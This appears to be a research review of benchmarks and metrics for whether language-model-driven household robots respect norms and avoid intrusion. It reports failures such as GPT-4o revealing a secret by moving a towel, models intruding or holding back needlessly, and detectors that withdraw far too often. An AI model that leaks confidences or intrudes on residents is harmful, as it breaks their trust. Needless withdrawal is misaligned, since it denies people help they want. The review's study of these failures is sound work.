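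One episode shows why secrets are hard to keep for a robot that acts as well as talks. Margaret tells the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Arthur then asks it to get the guest towel ready if a friend is coming and to put it away if not. Either action would reveal whether a friend is coming, so the robot should leave the towel where it is. GPT-6 Astra did so and suggested that Arthur ask Margaret. GPT-4o moved the towel to the living-room table.

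### What fine-tuning added

The fine-tuned model in the table learned from about 504,000 examples of single decisions by a robot. The examples came from sources including robot demonstrations, recorded conversations, generated stories and photographs taken in real homes. The model's success rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9%.

Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the model carrying out its decisions more reliably. Before training, it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing. Rewriting the prompt without training produced about half as large a gain, raising the score to 39.6%. After fine-tuning, the share of safety episodes in which the model aimed at an appropriate response fell from 60% to 55%.

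Almost a quarter of the training examples also came from the benchmark's simulator, although with different houses and residents. Kim and colleagues therefore do not treat the gain as evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere. Given this result, developers could check whether a robot that seems rude has simply failed to issue the right command.

### Why LUDIUS scores are higher than NormAct scores

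The two benchmarks measure different things, and no model was tested on both. Their headline figures, a quarter of unstated norms kept on one and good behavior more than 80% of the time on the other, therefore don't show that models improved.

LUDIUS gives the robot the household's rules in advance. In the prompt, it instructs the robot to behave as "a considerate member of the household would" and says that waiting is a valid choice. The robot can also look up facts from earlier in the week, in a history where it always responded correctly. NormAct provides none of this in its basic condition, and its prompt focuses on completing the task.

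The models follow the rules they receive. To check that they were not relying on general knowledge of Korean customs, the researchers reversed some of the rules, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where one of seven models had passed an episode under the original rule, the same model also passed under the reversed rule. This ability would help Priya once she had stated her rule, but it doesn't show how the robot would behave before then.

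The software around the model also has a large effect on the pass rate. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the household episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and prompts. That 33-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the leading models and Kimi K3.

The age of the models probably matters too. NormAct used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the best scores in LUDIUS came from later models. LUDIUS also covers many skills besides respecting norms, such as understanding hints and comforting someone, and some of these are easier for a language model. Running the newest models on NormAct without hints would show how much of the difference is real progress. Until someone does, the LUDIUS scores are the better guide to a robot whose household has told it the rules, and NormAct's to a new robot that hasn't been told them.

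### Judging an action from a picture

Other benchmarks test whether a model can judge if a robot's action would be appropriate in a given scene. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,035 scenes from a robot's point of view, 223 of them real photographs and the rest generated. The scenes are set in places such as homes, hospitals, shops and temples. People labelled 3,171 possible actions as proper or improper.

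The score averages two F1 values, one for proper and one for improper actions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 73.9, compared with 89.6 for people. The researchers also grouped the actions by the social issues they raised, including privacy and proxemics. GPT-5.5 came closest to people and was particularly strong on privacy and politeness. Most models had more trouble with actions that depended on someone's emotional state.

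Questions about space were harder. A second test marked four regions or paths on a picture and required the model to choose every one that was suitable for the robot. The best model, a small open one called Qwen3-VL, scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6, while people scored 84.4. A robot might therefore recognize that it should keep out of people's way and still choose a bad place to stand.

GPT-5.5 sometimes intruded and sometimes held back too much. At one event, it chose a route because the route was far from the people at the centre of attention, but the robot would have ended up in the photographer's picture. In another scene, a man was changing with his bedroom door open, and the model was reluctant to have the robot close the door. The annotators thought the robot could appropriately close it to protect his privacy.

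Nearly all the models the researchers tested on distorted images did worse, especially when the distortion imitated a fisheye lens. This is a practical concern for robots with fisheye cameras, such as NEO.

The researchers also tried giving models a document about good conduct for the robot's role. On the generated scenes, the document raised the score of a weaker model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, from 60.3 to 69.2, but barely changed GPT-5.5's score. This fits the NormAct result for retrieved rules, since a strong model probably already knows most of what such a document contains.

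A later dataset, RobotEQ-Video, uses short videos. Che, Fang and Lian (2026), in *How to Learn from Videos through Recursive Self-Improvement for Socially Proactive Intelligence?*, used it to test a method called ReMVP on eight small open models. Before judging a robot's possible actions, the model writes itself a note about the people, norms and boundaries in the video. The software improves the instructions for writing these notes in four steps:

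1. The model judges a batch of actions with and without its notes.
2. The software counts the judgements that the notes corrected and subtracts those that they spoiled. If they corrected nine and spoiled four, the gain is five.
3. The model reads the results and proposes new instructions, which the software keeps only if the gain rises.
4. The software checks the best instructions on separate videos before adopting them.

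All eight models improved with the revised instructions. Qwen3-VL's score, an average of accuracy and F1, rose from 69.8 to 74.8. With the original instructions, two of the eight models did worse than with no notes. Asking a model to think about manners before it acts therefore does not always help, and developers should test the wording. The experiment did not include any of the largest models.

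These tests have one right answer for everyone. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) instead asked ten people which of five reasonable actions they would prefer in each of 1,800 scenes. Models then tried to predict each person's choices, with or without a profile based on a questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and similar traits. The best score rose from 65.6 without profiles to 74.8 with them. However, the scores with profiles use whichever form of profile worked best for each person and model, so a form chosen in advance would probably help less. The questionnaire also has 78 items, which is a lot for a visitor to answer.

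### Knowing the norm and acting on it

Models do very well when someone describes a situation and asks about the norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) used GPT-4o to generate 30 short stories about five familiar norms, including knocking before entering a room. In some stories a character followed the norm, and in others someone broke it and was sometimes advised or scolded. Five models, including GPT-4o, answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

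GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories. They did less well when the same stories appeared as comic strips, which suggests that some of the difficulty is in getting the facts from an image.

GPT-4o also took the LUDIUS test and passed only 24.3% of episodes, partly because it often omitted the speech command. When Kim and colleagues ignored execution and judged only the intended response, it was appropriate in just 40% to 65% of episodes, depending on the simulated week. The stories were much simpler than the household episodes, so the difference in scores does not measure the gap between knowing and acting. But it does show that a high score on questions about knocking is weak evidence that a robot will knock.

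The NormAct hints are better evidence of the gap, because each model faced the same scenes with and without the rule. In Shen and colleagues' privacy test, GPT-5 likewise did much better at choosing from a list of actions than at writing its own plan. A list helps because it contains the considerate option, but a robot at Priya's door has to come up with the idea of waiting or looking elsewhere.

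EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark, showed models first-person videos of everyday activities and asked them to choose the best next action, and the reason for it, from a list. The best score at the time was 54%. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and people have questioned the benchmark's answers. *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers often disagreed with EgoNormia's labels, particularly where the labels neglected safety or coordination with other people. In a video of someone mowing a lawn, the next action labelled correct was to rake up the clippings.

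Li and colleagues removed the list. Their benchmark, NoRA, has 1,420 first-person clips, and a model has to propose reasonable next actions, state the visible facts and explain which facts support which action. Software compares the answer with a reference and gives three scores between 0 and 1, for the actions (A), the facts (F) and the links between them (S). The overall score for a clip is:

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

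A model that describes a scene perfectly but proposes no sensible action therefore gets a low score. If A is 0.1 and the other two are 0.8, R is 0.4, whereas the simple average would be 0.57.

GPT-5.2, the best of the 12 models tested, averaged 0.385. Most models did better at recognising facts than at finding the range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the person wearing the camera holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player. Qwen3-VL recognised the game and proposed serving over the net, which would have meant ignoring the player waiting to take the shuttlecock.

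A sensible action can score badly if the reference does not include it, so a score of 0.385 does not mean that the model behaves reasonably 38.5% of the time. When three people proposed an action for each of 30 clips, their average match with the reference was only 0.257. GPT-5.2's chosen actions averaged 0.370 on the full set, though the comparison is not fair because the people had different instructions and fewer clips. The clips also show what a person might do next, which a robot would not always be welcome to do.

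If models are better at identifying norms than at following them, a robot could have its model review each plan before it moves. For the charger errand, the review prompt might be "Who else does this plan affect, and would they mind?" This might help, since even a broad reminder nearly doubled compliance in NormAct. But the reviewer could reject every plan that involves another person, so developers would need to measure joint success with and without the review, including on errands where the robot should go in.

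## Why intrusion is hard to measure

A benchmark can mark an action as wrong because its developers decided the correct answer in advance. In a home, someone has to find out whether the robot intruded, and the person affected may not know. For example, someone who doesn't realize that a robot in the hall overheard her phone call can't report it.

Researchers have no agreed measure of intrusion. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots trained by deep reinforcement learning, found that 65% of papers reported how often the robot reached its goal, but only 27% used a measure of comfort or intrusion. The survey's "intrusion time ratio" counts how often the robot enters the path a person is about to take. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* defines its "intrusion ratio" as the share of time the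 robot spends too close to someone. A robot parked beside someone's chair would score well on the first measure but badly on the second.

### What each measure misses

Asking people is the most direct method, and Francis and colleagues describe ratings from people who were in the encounter as the gold standard. But they warn that the more feedback researchers request, the more they disrupt the situation they are studying. Asking Priya about every visit could bother her more than the visits themselves, while waiting until evening would mean relying on her memory. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) add that people tend to choose middling answers and that repeating a questionnaire affects the responses.

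Wording also matters. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) includes the statement "This robot is physically intrusive". A person could honestly disagree with that statement even while a robot filmed them from across the room.

Software can calculate a robot's time inside people's personal space without asking anyone. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, ran eight versions of a robot's navigation software through eight situations, such as passing someone in a corridor, five times each. Ten cameras tracked the robot and the people to within millimetres over the 320 runs. From this tracking data, software calculated how long the robot spent in each of Hall's zones around the nearest person.

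Even with precise tracking, researchers have to decide where the zones should end. RESONATE's personal zone extends to 1.2 m, while the one in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation* stops at 0.45 m. A robot that stayed 0.8 m from someone throughout a visit would be in that person's personal space the whole time by the first definition and never by the second. RESONATE also includes failed runs in its social measures, while the other study leaves them out because they are often short and end abruptly. Leaving them out would hide a case where a robot got stuck beside someone's desk.

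The distance between a robot and a person also can't show which of them made room. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) argues that most navigation measures miss such differences in cooperation. Changes in people's paths can reveal these differences, as in SACSoN's comparison with a stopped robot, but not when the person is sitting down. Changes in people's work can also miss a disturbance, because someone may keep up their output by trying harder.

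Bodily signals can change within seconds and don't depend on what people choose to report. Gupta and colleagues had 17 people sit in an apartment while one or two four-legged robots walked around. Sensors recorded the participants' heartbeats and the electrical conductance of their skin, which changes with arousal. The participants showed stronger signs of stress with robots present than while watching a nature film before and after.

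Software then classified data from people it had not been trained on as coming from either the encounters or the film. It missed 17.5% of encounters and mistook 30% of the robot-free periods for encounters. The film was meant to relax people, so part of the difference between the two may come from the film rather than the robot. Detecting a robot's presence also doesn't show that the robot is intruding, since a person's pulse might rise because they are delighted to meet a robot dog.

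Observers can rate many encounters without disturbing anyone, but they see less than the people involved. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 calculated measures with 70 people's ratings of 24 real robot runs. It concluded that the measures captured some aspects of the robot's behaviour but missed important subjective ones.

The raters watched animations from above, which showed speeds and distances but not faces or intentions. People who had been there might have agreed with the measures even less. One rating was for unobtrusiveness, defined as moving around without people noticing. A robot listening silently outside Priya's door would fit that definition but would still be intruding.

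### When the measures disagree

In several experiments described earlier, the result depended on the measure. A narrow room made most people feel more constrained by an approaching humanoid but did not change where they stopped it. In the building experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, better-timed interruptions raised the robot's ratings but not people's output. Almost half of the participants in the study by Hriscu and colleagues preferred the more intrusive robot.

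These results need not contradict each other. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of wearable robot arms, measured skin conductance as an arm entered the space near someone's body and used questionnaires to record their later judgement. Priya might be startled when the robot comes in and still be glad, a minute later, that it brought tea.

For intrusion, her later judgement should usually count most, because the definition depends on what she wants. The other measures can help researchers choose which visits to ask her about. For privacy, researchers would have to tell her what the robot saw or heard and then ask whether she minds, because she can't object to something she never noticed.

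### When nothing happens

The best result of an encounter is often that nothing noticeable happens, as when Priya finishes her call without knowing that the robot came to the door. Testers need many such encounters to learn anything from them.

Suppose they check 300 independent encounters and find no intrusions. If the true rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is:

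(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a robot goes through 300 test encounters without intruding, testers can say with 95% confidence that its intrusion rate is below about 1%. When there are no intrusions, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters. A rate of 1% may still be too high, because a robot that meets people 20 times a day would intrude about once every five days. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without an intrusion.

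The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, which is seldom true when the same people take part repeatedly. In RESONATE, Trepella and colleagues compared navigation software over 320 runs involving only 30 people. They were not counting intrusions, but suppose that nobody had objected in any run. If each person would react the same way every time, the runs would amount to 30 independent observations, and the share of people who would object could be as high as 9.5%.

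A robot can also have a clean record because it had few chances to intrude. If only 60 of the 300 encounters involved someone who was busy, the testers could estimate only that the robot's rate of intruding on busy people is below 4.9%.

Unreported intrusions weaken the result further. People who were alone volunteered information about only 15% of the hallway coffee robot's errors. If people reported intrusions equally rarely, 300 encounters without a complaint would show only that the intrusion rate was below about 6.6%.

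### Why a good detector withdraws too often

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. Suppose that 5% of a robot's encounters would be intrusions if it carried on, and that its detector is right 90% of the time both when the robot would intrude and when it wouldn't. In 1,000 encounters, the results would be:

| | Would intrude | Would not intrude |
|---|---|---|
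| Robot withdraws | 45 | 95 |
| Robot carries on | 5 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Only 45 of the robot's 140 withdrawals (32%) are warranted. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of encounter, 90% of its withdrawals would be warranted. A developer who knew only the test result might not expect so many unwarranted withdrawals.

A detector with the error rates Gupta and colleagues found would do worse. If it missed 17.5% of intrusions and raised a false alarm in 30% of other encounters, only about 13% of its withdrawals would be warranted.

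A single accuracy figure hides this problem, because a robot that never withdrew would score 95%, higher than the detector's 90%. Researchers therefore need to report both the share of would-be intrusions that the robot misses and the share of harmless encounters from which it withdraws. Either rate alone would be misleading, since a robot that always withdrew would miss no intrusions.

Whether the detector is worth using depends on those rates and on how much harm each kind of error does. In the charger example, an intrusion lost 10 points and waiting lost 0.5. At those values, 140 withdrawals would lose 70 points and prevent a loss of 450, so the robot should use the detector even though two-thirds of its withdrawals are unnecessary. If the robot were carrying an inhaler, the same 95 false alarms could be dangerous.

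### Disagreement about the right answer

Both error rates depend on somebody deciding which encounters were intrusions. Usually, several people judge a scene, and their most common answer, the majority label, counts as correct. The label is the same whether three out of five people would let the robot knock or all five would.

Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, a benchmark about robots moving through crowds, defined a score that keeps the disagreement. Fang and colleagues use it in RobotEQ too. It is called probability of agreement (PA):

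PA = (1/N) Σ (number of raters who gave the model's answer / number of raters)

The sum covers all N questions, so PA is the chance that a randomly chosen rater agrees with the model on a randomly chosen question. A second version, consensus-weighted PA, takes the share of raters who agree with the model on each question and divides it by the share who gave the most common answer, so a model can get a perfect score even when raters disagree.

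Suppose five people answer two questions. All five say that the robot should not enter during a call, and three of the five say that it may knock. A model could score as follows:

| Model's answers | Match with majority labels | PA | Consensus-weighted PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't enter, may knock | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Don't enter, don't knock | 50% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Enter, may knock | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

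The last two models score equally well against majority labels but differently on PA, because one disagrees with most people on a close question and the other would walk in when everyone says not to.

A model can score higher than a typical person without behaving better around people. In this example, each rater agrees with the other four 70% of the time on average, so a model that always gives the majority answer outscores a typical rater. Munje and colleagues therefore also compare models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

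PA depends on who the raters are. In RobotEQ, at least three people labelled each action, and experts decided whether to discard the actions that caused the most disagreement. Fang and colleagues had selected the raters for how well they matched the majority's answers on a trial set, after an expert had adjusted those answers. All the raters had strong academic records and knew about recent work on robots. This screening probably removed careless raters, but it could also have removed people with sincere, unusual objections.

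Even people with the same instructions can apply different standards. In the 2018 interruption study by Banerjee and colleagues, two hidden operators were told to judge each moment as a still picture, ignore the schedule, and treat the robot's tasks and the person's as equally important. One never interrupted anyone during a build. The other liked to send the robot as people were finishing, and on average 8.7% of that operator's interruptions came during a build.

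When the robot interrupted a build or its final moments, people took a median of 20.7 seconds to start the robot's task with the bolder operator and 9.6 seconds with the cautious one. But participants rated the robot's timing and considerateness about the same with either operator. Each operator handled only seven participants, so the ratings could have missed a modest difference.

Two of the researchers labelled recordings under the same instructions and agreed almost perfectly. Colleagues on a project may come to share a standard, so their agreement is weak evidence that a household would agree too.

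### Who takes part, and where

A robot's first visit is unusual because people are curious about it. Francis and colleagues note that people behave differently around a robot on the tenth encounter than on the hundredth. Familiarity can also hide faults. Some developers told them about robots that had done well around the development team but then hit visitors, probably because the team had learned to keep out of the way.

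*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) describes a way to track changes in people's comfort around a robot. People rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after every encounter, and the researchers calculated both the average and the change over time. The average alone would not distinguish someone whose ratings fell from 8 to 6 to 4 from someone whose ratings rose from 4 to 6 to 8.

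People may also be polite to the researchers who built the robot, or feel safer because a researcher is nearby. Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Methodological Issues in HRI*, rented an apartment for their experiments because people in an earlier trial, held in a converted conference room, had sometimes felt judged. An operator stayed in the room for safety. Earlier participants had found an operator's presence reassuring, but Priya would be alone with the robot.

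In the same study, 42 people experienced a robot bringing them a snack from several directions, both in person and on video. Their comfort ratings were similar in both. When seated at a table, for example, they preferred the robot to approach from the front left or front right, and liked approaches from behind least. Their judgements of efficiency matched less well. On video, they thought approaches from the front were more efficient, but in person they had no clear preference.

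Some of the similarity may have come from the same people answering the same questions twice. Participants had also called the robot over each time, so the study provides little evidence about unwanted visits. *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, an earlier pilot, also found moderate to high agreement, but warned against replacing live trials with video.

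*Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap between what people say and what they do. In the study, 385 people watched first-person films of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door, and 26 others met the robot at the same spot. Both groups rated the robot as more socially intelligent when it turned its head and asked for help than when it waited silently. Viewers of the silent robot averaged 3.37 out of 5 on a question meant to measure whether they would help, but only one of the 13 people who met the silent robot in person opened the door.

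The viewers were also older (39 on average, compared with 21), which may explain some of the gap. But researchers should be just as wary of asking viewers whether they would mind an interruption. Simulated residents are an even weaker test, because developers decide when they show annoyance.

Narrow samples limit many of these results. The RESONATE participants were Italians aged 20 to 40, three-quarters of them men, and most had some familiarity with robots. The people who met Hauser and colleagues' robot were all aged 18 to 28. Results from these groups can't show how a robot should behave around an 80-year-old, or in a home with different customs about closed doors.

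Bystanders are the hardest people to include in a study. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to respect participants' privacy and obtain informed consent, but a visitor may walk into the robot's view before anyone can ask. Stopping every visitor for a survey would also intrude. If researchers survey only people who signed up in advance, they leave out those with the least say over the robot. As a compromise, researchers could keep no images of visitors and offer them a single optional question as they leave.

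### A test procedure

None of these studies combines everything needed to measure intrusion and over-deference together. The following procedure would do so, although nobody has yet tested it as a whole:

1. Before the test, write down what counts as an intrusion and as a needless withdrawal, including any distance or time limits.
2. Build pairs of scenes that differ in one relevant fact. In one scene, Priya is talking to her client behind a half-closed door, and in the other she is on hold. Everything else, including the errand, stays the same.
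3. Have at least five people judge each scene without knowing which software will control the robot. Include people in Priya's position as well as Sam's, and record each group's answers separately.
4. Run the robot live in every scene. Where the raters largely agree, count both missed intrusions and needless withdrawals. Where they don't, report the probability of agreement for each group.
5. Send the robot into homes for several weeks, with a researcher present only at the start. Each evening, ask residents about a few visits, including some that seemed uneventful, and compare the first week with the last.
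6. Offer visitors and other bystanders the optional question, and report their answers separately from the owner's.
7. Use the home visits to estimate how common would-be intrusions are, then recalculate what share of the robot's withdrawals would be warranted at that rate.

The paired scenes are necessary because home visits contain few missed intrusions. In the 1,000 encounters above, the robot carried on 860 times and intruded in five of those. Researchers would have to ask about 172 of those 860 encounters, on average, to find one missed intrusion.

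Testing on too few scenes also makes the results imprecise. If the robot withdraws needlessly in 10 of 100 harmless scenes, its true rate of needless withdrawal could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Across that range, if 5% of real encounters were intrusions and the robot caught 90% of them, between 21% and 49% of its withdrawals would be warranted. To narrow this much, developers would need several hundred harmless scenes and several hundred intrusive ones, from enough households that one unusually patient family couldn't decide the result.
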